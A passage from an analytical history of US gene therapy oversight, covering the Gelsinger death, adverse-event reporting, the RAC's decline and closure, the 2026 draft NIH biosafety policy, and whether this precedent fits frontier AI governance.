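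The researchers planned to treat 18 patients in six groups of three, roughly tripling the dose from one group to the next. If one patient had a reaction of grade 3 (severe) or worse, the trial had to stop until the researchers could give the FDA and the university's IRB an acceptable explanation. In the fourth group, one patient's liver enzymes rose to grade 3. The FDA allowed the researchers to continue, but the next patient had the same reaction. This time they treated another patient without contacting the agency, and that patient also had the same reaction. The researchers sent the FDA a written summary about two months after the treatments and moved on to a higher dose without discussing it. Raper admitted that they should have called.

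Gelsinger was the second patient in the last group, which received the highest dose. The first patient had already developed a severe fever and a severe drop in phosphate, though both passed. The FDA said it had agreed that men would not be among the first two patients in a group, and that the university had asked for an exception for the fifth group but not for the sixth. Raper remembered having permission for the fifth group and those after it.

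By the second evening Gelsinger was essentially comatose. His lungs and other organs failed, and he died on September 17, four days after the infusion. Blood tests showed an immune reaction that did not subside as the other patients' reactions had. The virus had spread beyond his liver to his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow. Doctors presume he was the first person to die as a direct result of gene transfer.

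### The missing adverse-event reports

The NIH Guidelines required researchers to report any serious adverse event immediately, which in practice meant a death, a life-threatening reaction, a hospital stay, a lasting disability or a birth defect. Some researchers were already resisting this requirement. In July and August 1999, NIH received several reports marked confidential, which kept the RAC from discussing them in public. Two weeks before Gelsinger died, the committee declared that reports of serious adverse events should not be confidential.

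After his death, NIH wrote to about 70 investigators using the same or similar methods and asked for their safety data. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, a summary of press reports from February 2000, states that the investigators disclosed 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen. The remaining 39, the number people often cite, were 5.6% of the total.

Researchers had reported on time 39 of the 691 events NIH first counted, or about 6%, but California Healthline's *Human Trials* reports that NIH later raised the total to 970. The share reported on time would be about 4% if researchers had reported none of the additional 279 events on time, and about a third if they had reported all of them on time, so compliance was poor in either case.

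The figure also covers only trials that used adenovirus, and it does not mean that gene therapy harmed 691 people. The NIH rule covered every serious event, whatever its cause, and many of the patients had advanced cancer or other severe diseases. One man in a different gene therapy trial, for example, died because an injection needle had punctured the sac around his heart. The FDA was receiving 20 to 30 reports a week on gene therapy, so the figure does not show that the whole government was uninformed. FDA rules, however, required urgent reports only when an event was serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment.

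Some researchers said they thought the duty to report to NIH had ended when it lost its power to approve trials. This excuse is weak because NIH repeated the requirement in every letter of approval, but it fits the working group's view that the change had made the RAC look unimportant. Others admitted that public reports of deaths could frighten investors. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) reported that at least six deaths had gone unreported to NIH. Reporting was a condition of NIH funding, but NIH had not been checking whether researchers complied.

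### Whether stronger public review would have saved Gelsinger

The details of the case give only limited support to the claim that a stronger committee would have prevented the death, even though researchers had ignored the RAC's condition and its reporting rules.

The RAC approved this trial at a public meeting in 1995, after seeing the animal data, including the monkey deaths. It still had approval power over novel trials then and lost it in October 1997. Batshaw told the committee that Gelsinger received his dose almost two and a half years after the first patient, so the trial must have begun in the first half of 1997. The loss of approval power therefore came too late to explain what happened to Gelsinger. The 1995 agreement matters more, because it let the FDA settle the final design after the RAC had finished its review.

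The evidence gives no good reason to think Gelsinger would have lived if the researchers had infused the virus into a vein, as the RAC asked, though his immune reaction might have been different. Anne Pilaro, an FDA toxicologist, told the 1999 meeting that in animals the virus became toxic to the liver above a certain dose, whether it was infused into an artery or a vein. Monkeys had also died after infusions into a vein. Using an artery also did not keep the virus inside Gelsinger's liver.

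A second public discussion, about the artery, might have helped indirectly by giving RAC members a chance to ask about the dose. Wilson later concluded that toxicity rose very little at first and then very steeply, so tripling the dose each time could take a trial from mild reactions to a catastrophe in one step. A committee with experts on viruses might have seen this earlier. But the researchers already believed from their animal work that the safe range ended abruptly, and they had still accepted a top dose that was about a seventeenth of the one that had killed monkeys.

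Better reporting from other trials would probably not have provided a clear warning either. After the death, the FDA telephoned the sponsors of similar trials, and none had seen anything like it. The most relevant signs in the Pennsylvania trial might have gone unreported even with perfect compliance with the NIH rule. If a patient does not need to go to hospital, a rise in liver enzymes can be severe enough to halt a trial but not "serious" in the sense that required a report.

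The most immediate failure before Gelsinger's death was that the researchers did not stop when their own rules required it. If they had called the FDA after the third severe reaction, the agency might have lowered the doses, ended the trial, or let them continue, as it had after the first. The researchers broke an agreement with a regulator that could shut them down, so giving the RAC more authority would not have solved the problem. According to California Healthline, officials told a Senate hearing that staff shortages had led them to rely on written reports instead of inspections. More inspectors would have protected Gelsinger better than more public meetings.

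Public review was more useful after Gelsinger died. About 450 people attended each of the first two days of the RAC's December 1999 meeting, where the Pennsylvania team had to explain its decisions in front of competitors, regulators and his family. Researchers from other institutions compared their results and agreed that they had no common way to measure a dose of adenovirus. The FDA could have gathered the same information privately, but other scientists and future volunteers would have learned much less.

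Parents of children with OTC deficiency also spoke and begged the committee not to stop the research. Gelsinger's father, Paul, asked researchers and regulators to keep working together. In March 2000 the RAC rejected a petition for a temporary moratorium on trials with viral vectors, a decision that the industry group BIO (2000) reported with approval.

### The reforms of 2000 to 2004

NIH had asked a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and public representatives whether the RAC should get its approval power back. The group advised against it in July 2000, partly because other bodies already reviewed the safety and scientific merit of each trial. It unanimously proposed instead that the local biosafety committee withhold its approval until the RAC had finished its review and, for a novel trial, until the investigator had replied. Investigators could still reject the RAC's advice,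 but would have to explain why in a public document. *Splicing Life* had proposed a similar power for the RAC's successor, but over federal agencies instead of researchers.

The group disagreed about whether NIH should keep collecting adverse event reports. Some members thought it should stop, because the FDA already collected them and the duplication confused researchers without making patients safer. The majority replied that the FDA could not publish what it received, so NIH needed its own copies. They wanted the two agencies to use the same definitions and deadlines, and a standing panel to analyse the reports before presenting them to the public.

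Three members, including the ethicist Ruth Macklin, who also sat on the RAC, wanted to go further. They proposed that researchers report every serious event electronically as it happened, even if it seemed unrelated to the treatment, and that the data become public as soon as possible. Their best argument was that patients deciding whether to join or leave a trial needed the information at once. They also argued that nobody can reliably say which events are unrelated when a treatment is so new. But raw reports can mislead people when many patients are already dying, and RAC members doubted that the committee could handle the volume. The FDA had about 30 medical officers reading such reports.

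Later in 2000, NIH changed the Guidelines so that the RAC's review came before those of the local committees, which could then use its advice, for instance to correct a misleading consent form. The same year, the FDA announced a new plan for monitoring gene therapy trials. NIH later had a board of the RAC's clinical members analyse adverse events. The board met every quarter and reported trends to the full committee.

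In 2003, after serious adverse events in a trial for X-linked SCID, an inherited immune deficiency, the RAC sent recommendations to investigators. The FDA, which had the legal power to stop research, temporarily halted trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells, and eased the restrictions later that year. In March 2004, NIH and the FDA opened the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System, a public database where prospective volunteers could look up gene therapy trials.

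## How public review was narrowed and ended

Between 2016 and 2025 NIH restricted the RAC's public review of gene therapy trials, then ended it, and finally closed the RAC's successor committee. Special review of a technology can reasonably end when scientists understand its risks about as well as those of ordinary research, or when other bodies already do the same work. But a government can also withdraw support from a committee whose work is still needed. In 2014 NIH and its advisers relied mostly on the better understanding of risk, and in 2018 on the overlap with other bodies' work. The official reason in 2025 was efficiency.

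### The Institute of Medicine's assessment

NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC was still critical to the oversight of gene therapy trials and, if so, which trials it should review. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, chaired the institute's panel, which first met in June 2013. Medical Xpress (2013) reported the panel's conclusions that December, though the published assessment is dated 2014.

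By then researchers had run hundreds of gene therapy trials. According to the summary published by the National Academies, gene transfer had not created infectious germs, accidentally changed the DNA that patients pass on, or harmed people outside the trials, which were several of the original fears. Trials had harmed patients, including Jesse Gelsinger, but many other new drugs can also cause dangerous reactions in volunteers, and the FDA and IRBs exist to deal with that risk.

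The Institute of Medicine panel held that regulators should ease any requirement that brings no benefit. It thought the RAC's review of individual trials now offered something unique only in special circumstances. It pointed to Britain, which had moved most of its gene therapy committee's duties to other reviewers. But its evidence that this had not hurt patients came from people working in drug development, who stood to gain from less review.

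The panel wanted public discussion to continue. It asked NIH to keep registering every trial, so that reviewers could compare harmful reactions across trials and the public could look up trials in the database that opened in 2004. It also asked the Director to consider a similar forum for other new medical technologies, such as nanomedicine, which puts extremely small particles into the body. The RAC would continue until NIH had set up a new process.

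### The three criteria

The panel recommended public review only for trials that met at least one of three criteria and that the FDA and local committees could not adequately assess on their own.

- The trial uses a vector, genetic material or method of delivery that nobody has tried in people before, so the risk is unknown.
- The evidence of safety comes from a new kind of animal or laboratory model whose value nobody has confirmed.
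- The treatment may have toxic effects that are not widely known, which could make it hard for local and federal reviewers to judge the trial rigorously.

The Director could also choose a trial that raised significant social or ethical concerns. The panel wanted the Director to choose the trials, in consultation with other reviewers, because the RAC had been choosing which trials it reviewed and could keep creating work for itself.

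The panel defined novelty narrowly. A new disease, a vulnerable group of patients or a first attempt at enhancing healthy people would not make a trial novel, since other agencies could judge those matters case by case. In the 1990s Inder Verma's group had treated new diseases and vulnerable patients as reasons for public review.

The panel illustrated the criteria with three of the ten trials the RAC had most recently picked for public discussion. One would test a virus in patients whose brain cancer had returned. The virus carries a gene that turns an oral drug into a poison inside tumour cells. In an earlier trial that delivered the virus inside the skull, one patient developed a cough, a fever and a partly collapsed lung, with large amounts of virus in the blood. The new trial would infuse the virus into a vein, but the protocol and consent form contained almost no comparison of the risks.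 The panel thought this trial might still qualify for public review because the treatment could be toxic.

The panel would also have kept public review for a trial in children with giant axonal neuropathy, an inherited nerve disease that generally kills by age 30. Nobody had evaluated the gene or the way of delivering it before.

It would have dropped the review of a late-stage trial for head and neck cancer, because the gene, virus and route of administration were all familiar. RAC members had wanted to discuss why the researchers had added chemotherapy drugs not used in the previous stage of testing, and why no group of patients would receive chemotherapy with radiation. Those are sensible questions, but they could arise with any cancer drug, and the FDA could ask them in private.

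Francis Collins, the NIH Director, accepted the recommendations and promised to keep the power to select trials for public review and to use it if there was any doubt about a study's safety. NIH added the three criteria to the Guidelines in 2016. Finch and Gostin explain that IRBs and IBCs now determined whether a trial warranted the RAC's attention. NIH also assessed whether the trial met the criteria. That June the RAC publicly reviewed the first protocol for a trial of T cells, a type of immune cell, altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

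### From 20% to 1%

NIH says that historically only about 20% of gene therapy protocols went through public RAC review. After the 2016 change, NIH judged that only 1% met the criteria for public review.

The 20% figure is misleading as a description of the committee's history because the 2014 assessment gives it for a single year, and the share had been far higher in the early 1990s. The 1% figure depended on NIH's own judgment and on how often local committees thought a trial needed RAC review. A commenter on NIH's later proposal suggested that RAC members might have chosen more trials if given the opportunity.

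The panel's examples suggest that the drop should have been smaller. Two of the three trials it cited might still have qualified for public review. If two-thirds of all the trials that the RAC was selecting had qualified, the share in public review would have fallen from 20% to about 13%. Three hand-picked trials cannot support a precise estimate, and the panel wanted NIH to interpret the criteria strictly. But the difference between this estimate and the actual drop is large enough to suggest that the new procedure, as well as the growing familiarity of gene therapy, kept trials away from the RAC. NIH nevertheless cited the small number of qualifying trials as a reason to end the reviews.

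### The case for ending the reviews

In August 2018, Collins and FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA could handle gene therapy trials on its own, according to The Scientist's *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials*. NIH formally proposed the change on August 17 in *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018). Researchers would no longer register gene therapy trials with NIH or send it safety reports, and the RAC would stop reviewing individual trials.

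NIH argued that gene therapy received special oversight that other clinical research did not. The FDA had approved gene therapy products and drafted new guidance. The government had updated its general rules for protecting research subjects, and the public could look up trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a federal website. Collins later said that the duplicated oversight was "vexing to investigators who thought they had double jeopardy", according to Pink Sheet's *NIH Eyes Expansion Of US FDA Partnerships To Gene Therapy*. Jeffrey Kahn, who directed the bioethics institute at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that gene therapy no longer needed to be a special case.

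James Wilson, who helped lead the trial in which Gelsinger died, also supported the plan. He or his collaborators had presented to the RAC ten times. In *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, Wilson recalls that the committee's public recommendations often differed from the FDA's confidential ones and that researchers had no easy way to reconcile them. FDA officials at RAC meetings could not legally comment on what they had told him. The Pennsylvania trial had run into this problem over where to infuse the virus.

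But Wilson regretted losing the data that the RAC had made public. Gene therapies for different diseases often use the same virus, so a toxic reaction in one trial can warn researchers planning another. He gave the example of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier that can cause liver damage when it enters the bloodstream. In the early years, university scientists published almost all the important data. By 2018 companies were taking over much of the research, and they often released incomplete information through press releases and earnings reports.

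Wilson's point shows that the argument that NIH and the FDA duplicated each other's work is incomplete. The two agencies received many of the same documents, but the FDA had to keep them confidential. ClinicalTrials.gov made only some of the information public, and NIH acknowledged that its own database held more detail than was standard for other clinical research.

Bioethics Today's *Sunset on the RAC* asks whether reviewing individual trials in public was the best way to discuss gene therapy's effects on society. It probably was not, because people can debate enhancement or inherited changes without reviewing a particular protocol. But they can learn about an unexpected toxic reaction only if someone releases the data from the trial where it happened.

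### Objections and the decision of April 2019

Zach Adelman and other members of the RAC opposed the change in *Science*. NIH received 43 comments on its proposal, few of which supported or rejected it entirely. A minority of commenters wanted to keep the existing system. NIH (2019) answered the main objections when it announced its decision on April 26, 2019.

Some commenters, particularly those working in research ethics and oversight, said that the FDA, IRBs and ClinicalTrials.gov could not replace the RAC's open discussions, and that genome editing had brought new unknowns. NIH replied that its renamed committee could still discuss trends in gene therapy, but that there was not enough evidence to justify unique oversight of individual trials.

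Others warned that some biosafety committees lacked the expertise to review trials alone. They wanted these committees to be able to ask the RAC for help, especially with trials in children. NIH refused, saying that the committees could bring in outside experts and that the objection undermined their authority. The argument about authority is weak, because a committee can have full authority over a trial without knowing enough to judge it. In 2014, the Institute of Medicine had recognised that some local committees lacked the necessary expertise and had expected NIH to help them.

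Some people wanted the RAC's biosafety duties to stay in the NIH Guidelines because they thought a committee charter would protect those duties less well. NIH answered that agencies routinely put such duties in charters.

The decision took effect the same day. NIH stopped accepting protocols and safety reports for gene therapy trials and stopped updating its public database. Local biosafety committees still had to approve most trials, but NIH left consent forms and patients' adverse reactions to other reviewers. NIH also exempted treatment of a single patient under the FDA's expanded access rules, which let patients receive unapproved products outside trials. Some commenters had pointed out that the biological hazard was the same in those cases.

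NIH reduced oversight much further than the 2014 panel had recommended. The panel would have kept registration, the sharing of safety data, and public review of exceptional trials. Collins had also promised to keep his power to send a trial to the RAC, but NIH gave it up while he was still Director.

Edward Hammond, whose requests for minutes had revealed the local committees' poor records, criticised the result in a briefing for Third World Network (2020), an international advocacy group. He argued that these committees had been the first line of defence against biotechnology accidents and were now effectively the last as well. This is a slight exaggeration, because the FDA still regulated gene therapy trials and the NIH Director still had to approve certain laboratory experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it. NIH had to publish those proposals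 for 15 days of comment but no longer had to bring them before the RAC.

### What NExTRAC could do

NIH changed the RAC's name to NExTRAC and broadened its scope to all emerging biotechnology. The renamed committee first met in December 2019, and its meetings were generally open to the public.

The charter of June 2023, reproduced in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, allowed the NIH Director to appoint up to 25 voting members, most of whom had to know about the relevant science. Including experts in ethics, law or public health was optional, whereas the RAC had needed at least four members from such fields. In practice, NExTRAC included a professor of law and bioethics, a political scientist and the chairperson of a health organisation in Alaska.

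The committee published a framework for choosing topics in 2020, a report on gene drives in 2021 and one on data science in 2023. A gene drive spreads an inherited trait through a population faster than normal inheritance would. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, but an accidental release could be hard to reverse. Finch and Gostin credit the committee's work on gene drives for changes to the NIH Guidelines in 2024.

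NExTRAC did not review individual trials or collect safety reports, and its charter directed it to subjects on which NIH asked for advice. Finch and Gostin discuss a critic, Cargill, who faults the committee for not taking up xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissues into people. Members had mentioned it as a possible topic at their first meeting. Cargill also argues that NExTRAC did not give local committees the specialist help that the RAC had provided. Finch and Gostin reply that the committee never expected to address every technology that deserved discussion, but they agree that its structure and limited resources prevented sustained work on so many subjects.

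### The end of NExTRAC

In May 2025 NExTRAC's members learned that their committee would close as part of a wider federal effort to improve efficiency. The committee's 2023 charter put its annual operating cost at $205,134, plus $234,133 for the equivalent of one and a half staff positions, for a total of just under $440,000. NIH invested nearly $18 billion in clinical research in the 2022 fiscal year, roughly 41,000 times the committee's estimated annual cost.

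Closing the committee could not speed up trials, because trials did not need its approval. Finch and Gostin similarly say that advisory forums are unlikely to make regulation less efficient. Gostin had chaired the panel that in 2014 recommended less review of individual trials, so he was not defending every form of oversight.

NExTRAC's modest output, three reports in nearly six years, was a better argument for closing it. But the committee met only about twice a year, and NIH largely controlled its topics and resources. NIH could have changed those arrangements if it wanted more from the committee.

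The charter was due to expire on June 30, 2025 unless NIH renewed it. NIH apparently extended it, because the committee held its last meeting on September 29. The agenda in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* (2025) scheduled two hours online, with 25 minutes for welcomes and tributes and most of the remaining time for a draft report about including the public in planning clinical research. NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya told members that public discussion of emerging biotechnology would continue through "alternative avenues", but it was not immediately clear what those would be.

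The closure supports the argument of those who wanted to keep the RAC's duties in the NIH Guidelines. NIH invited public comment before it tried to abolish the RAC in 1996 and before it removed the committee from the Guidelines in 2019. By 2025, the successor's duties were set out only in a charter, which NIH could let lapse without inviting public comment.

### The draft biosafety policy of 2026

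On September 9, 2025, three weeks before NExTRAC's last meeting, NIH (2025) announced that it would modernise its biosafety rules. The subject was not on the committee's final agenda, even though NIH had said in 2019 that it would consult NExTRAC or other committees, as needed, about changes to the Guidelines. Instead, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, officials held six regional listening sessions, met professional societies and trade associations, and considered more than 200 comments.

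NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which came out on August 19, contains the draft that would replace the NIH Guidelines. Anyone could comment until October 19. The Guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

- natural germs that cause human disease
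- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
- toxins
- prions, misfolded proteins that can spread within the brain and destroy it, and similar proteins.

The policy would therefore cover a laboratory that studied a dangerous virus in its natural form, even if nobody there altered a gene. David Baltimore had wanted a similar focus on particular hazards in 1976. But the draft leaves out deliberate releases, so it would not cover a field test like the one with frost-preventing bacteria.

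NIH also published a comparison of the old and new rules. The main changes would affect local review.

| Subject | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Institution's commitment to NIH | It registers its biosafety committee and updates NIH every year | NIH must approve a written assurance of compliance, which lasts up to four years |
| Lower-risk laboratory work | A committee cannot delegate its review | One or a few committee members can approve several classes of experiment |
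| Gene therapy trials | The local committee approves all covered trials | The committee approves trials with products that can spread from the patient, multiply or insert themselves into DNA, or that need riskier procedures |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | The local committee can approve it for moderate-risk germs, while NIH decides first requests for more dangerous ones |
| Genetically modified plants | The local committee approves some experiments and receives notice of others | Not covered |
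| Incident reports | People can request them under the Freedom of Information Act | Institutions must post them online |

The public would learn about more accidents, including many that institutions do not have to report to NIH. Institutions would also have to use a standard template for their minutes, which should make it harder to post nearly empty ones. But under delegated review, a committee's two outside members could hear about some experiments only after a colleague had approved them.

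NIH would also set up a national centre to analyse accidents and near-misses. Institutions could send it confidential reports, and NIH would not use them to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. These protections might bring in information that people would otherwise withhold, as many gene therapy researchers did in the 1990s.

Following the policy would still be a condition of NIH funding. NIH would only encourage other organisations to follow it, and it asked commenters how to do that. Companies without NIH funding would remain in much the same position as in 1980.

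The draft does not provide for a national advisory committee. NIH would decide how to contain newly discovered or newly designed germs for which no standard recommendation exists. It would publish its decisions to allow lower containment for dangerous germs, along with an annual summary of incidents, but it would not have to discuss a case in public before deciding. People could still follow local decisions through the posted minutes and attend meetings that an institution chose to open.

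NIH had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026. The current Guidelines stay in force until a new policy replaces them, which under the draft would take effect six months after final publication.

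## Does the precedent fit frontier AI research?

People who want more oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build) often cite gene splicing as a case where oversight worked. Most of them mean the 1975 Asilomar conference and say little about the committee that turned the conference's recommendations into rules and kept revising them. In full, the argument from precedent has five premises.

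1. The risks of frontier AI are about as uncertain as those of gene splicing were in 1974.
2. A common lever can reach the people who do the research, as NIH money did.
3. Reviewers can sort experiments by risk before anyone carries them out.
4. Evidence about the risk builds up while safeguards are in place, so people can revise the rules.
5. Public review earns trust without stopping progress.

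If all five premises are true, something like the RAC should work for AI. They don't have to be perfectly true, since some were only roughly true of gene splicing.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Grace (2015) made the most detailed comparison in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies risks from AI. She asked whether Asilomar had shared six features that seemed to make efforts to prepare for AI unlikely to succeed. The danger from AI was new, few eminent scientists worried about it, and predicting it took complicated reasoning. The remedies might be useless for anything else, there was little chance to learn from mistakes, and people had to act fifteen years or more in advance.

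It had faced several of them, but Grace found two clear differences. Eminent biologists led the effort in the 1970s, whereas AI researchers in 2015 rarely led work on AI risk. Also, nobody at Asilomar was preparing for dangers fifteen years away. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants were busy enough with what was already possible.

Both differences between AI and gene splicing have shrunk since she wrote in 2015. In 2023 the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped draft a public call for a pause on systems that companies were about to train.

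Grace concluded that the Asilomar conference improved laboratory safety and probably helped scientists avoid regulation, but that the dangers it addressed turned out to be almost nonexistent. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a short summary of her conclusions, leaves open whether avoiding regulation was good for society.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an AI conference at Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers surveyed the attendees, had small groups revise a list of principles, and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Two of the resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that self-improving AI should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

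The AI meeting had little in common with the 1975 one beyond the venue. The biologists had matched types of experiment to levels of containment and deferred some experiments altogether. The AI principles do neither, and no funder was ready to enforce them as NIH had been in 1975. There was also some disagreement despite the 90% support. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed that people should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but worried that this principle distracted from more immediate problems such as job losses.

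The institute used the precedent again in March 2023, when it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute cited Asilomar as an earlier example of such a pause. It said that scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments, and that the conference had let experts prohibit some of them and design rules for the rest. This overstates what happened. The 1974 moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment, and the conference had no power to prohibit any. NIH issued the prohibitions sixteen months after the conference.

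A more important difference is that Cohen and Boyer signed a letter restricting their own experiments, while the 2023 letter was mainly a request that a few AI companies stop their work. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. The 2017 conference had no moratorium. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with outside experts, and the companies kept training larger models.

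The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 was about biotechnology, but one of its five themes was the overlap with AI. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that more than 300 people attended, including regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger researchers. Luis Campos, the historian who led the organisers, told them that people remember 1975 in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. People who cite Asilomar in arguments about AI usually have one of these versions in mind.

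The 2025 participants did not adopt a joint statement, which Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, counts as a failure. Instead, they spent three months drafting separate recommendations. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, 27 of these won the support of at least a tenth of the attendees. This low threshold lets a minority put its view on record, but meeting it does not show what the attendees as a whole wanted.

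Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the favourable lesson that oversight and innovation can coexist. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral prefers a different precedent from genetics, the international project to read all human DNA. Governments paid for much of that project, so it is a better model for public investment in AI than for restraining private companies.

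### The case against Asilomar as a model

Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, scholars of science and society, reject Asilomar as a model for any new technology. In *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argue that the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 took control of the debate by narrowing the problem to the risks they knew best, such as a microbe escaping from a laboratory. The public then had to defer to the scientists, and anyone who raised a wider question seemed not to understand the science. Senator Edward Kennedy similarly complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private".

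The authors think the questions Asilomar excluded came back later and did more damage. Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, patents on them, or their effects on farmers and food supplies. Those subjects then dominated the long fight over genetically modified crops, which included boycotts, destroyed test plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. The authors also doubt that the "handful" of public members on the RAC affected policy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that Asilomar's real legacy is the habit of letting scientists govern themselves, rather than any particular rule.

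The criticism of the agenda is convincing, since environmental release soon became the subject of a lawsuit that NIH lost. It is less clear that a broader agenda would have prevented the later conflicts. Brandt shows that West Germans were already arguing about human cloning and eugenics in the 1960s, and that the public debate there peaked in the mid-1980s. Asilomar did not cause those worries, but it did nothing to settle them. She also finds it ironic that molecular biologists in the late 1970s and early 1980s dismissed public fears as speculation, when members of the public were repeating what leading scientists had predicted in the 1960s.

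The critics' argument also applies more strongly to the conference than to the committee. A body modeled on the RAC of 1979, which had public members and open meetings, would avoid part of the objection. It could still be accused of tokenism, because the RAC's recorded votes don't show whether its public members ever changed an outcome.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, extend the criticism to AI. They argue that the 2017 principles and the 2023 letter promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority), gave the public little chance to take part, and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. They point out that leading industry critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent from the 2017 conference. They also say that the conference dwelt on speculative future disasters while systems already in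 use were causing documented harm, whereas the biologists had at least concentrated on hazards that experts understood.

Blue and Hogan's criticism that people were left out is stronger than their criticism that topics were. Only five of the 23 principles are listed as longer-term issues, and others deal with privacy, judicial decisions and the sharing of wealth. Blue and Hogan also describe a workshop whose conclusion is a problem for anyone who relies on the precedent. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar, organised it in 2000 to discuss whether the model still worked, and many of the original organisers attended. The participants concluded that it no longer did, because opinion on biotechnology had polarised and commercial interests had undermined the case for scientific self-government.

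### Whether the risks are comparably uncertain

Grace found neither the risk from recombinant DNA nor the risk from AI obviously easier to assess. In both cases people had little data and had to reason about subjects outside their own field. People argue about AI much as biologists argued about engineered microbes in the 1970s. Some biologists argued from natural selection that the microbes would compete poorly in the wild, while others imagined what would happen if everyone's gut bacteria changed.

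But biologists in 1974 mostly feared familiar harms, such as infections and cancer, and hospitals already knew how to isolate a patient. Grace's examples for AI include complete unemployment and government by nonhumans, for which nobody has a tested response. The biologists also left weapons off their agenda and concentrated on accidents, whereas deliberate misuse is a central worry with AI. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who showed in 2022 that a model intended for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons.

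Some of the harm from AI is also already known, whereas Berg's group acted before anyone had a product to sell or an injury to report. Blue and Hogan list discrimination, surveillance and damage to working conditions among the harms researchers have documented, and the institute accepts that such harms are real. A committee that exists to handle unknown risks may not be the right body to deal with them.

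The fears about gene splicing proved nearly baseless, but one case isn't enough to conclude that the fears about AI probably will too. Grace also points out that the scientists who urged caution didn't necessarily think a disaster was likely. A small chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions, even if the disaster never happens.

### Whether a common lever exists

NIH paid for most of the relevant research, so almost every academic biologist had to follow its rules. Private companies pay for frontier AI research, so no public funder can threaten to withdraw grants. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg's advice from 2008 that publicly funded scientists should agree on regulation with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late."

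People saw commercial uses for gene splicing from the start. Yi describes how Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed in 1969 that cells with recombinant genes could mass-produce human hormones. But the first such drug, human insulin, did not win approval until 1982, six years after the NIH issued its Guidelines. The rules therefore preceded the industry, unlike in AI, where the companies came first.

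Grace thought informal pressure could make up for the lack of legal authority. She reports that companies were never obliged to follow the Guidelines but apparently always did. She relies partly on Baltimore, who told her that everyone in industry obeyed. This overstates the case, because local laws bound some companies and many companies never registered a biosafety committee. The moratorium is better evidence, because scientists observed it even though nobody could enforce it.

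However, the moratorium involved few people. Clark says only a handful of laboratories could do the work in 1975. Frontier AI also has few developers, and the institute said its own request was addressed to "a very small pool of actors". Having few developers makes it easier to see who is complying but does not stop them from racing. The institute suspected that the leading laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today. Even in the 1970s, university scientists racing to clone the insulin gene broke the NIH rules.

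The 2023 signatories wanted authorities to track large pools of computing power, which anyone training a frontier model needs. Control over computing might replace control over grants as a way to enforce rules, and it could in principle reach every developer, including those who take no public money. But NIH already controlled the grants when it set up the RAC, whereas a government would probably need new legal powers to control computing in the same way.

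Fear of outside intervention can also make researchers more careful, whoever funds them. Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers at Asilomar had warned scientists that, if they were careless, "there would be others who would step in". Companies can respond to such warnings too, but only as long as they believe them.

### Whether reviewers can grade experiments in advance

In 1976 a biologist could look up the containment required for an experiment before starting it, based mainly on where the DNA came from and which bacteria would carry it. The institute proposed a comparable test for AI, based on the total computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training, and most researchers accept it as a rough guide to how powerful a model will be.

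A more powerful model isn't necessarily more dangerous, though, and a general-purpose model has no single use for a reviewer to assess. The 2023 letter also undermines the idea of grading models before training, because it objected to "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that nobody planned. If developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, a committee can't grade it accurately in advance.

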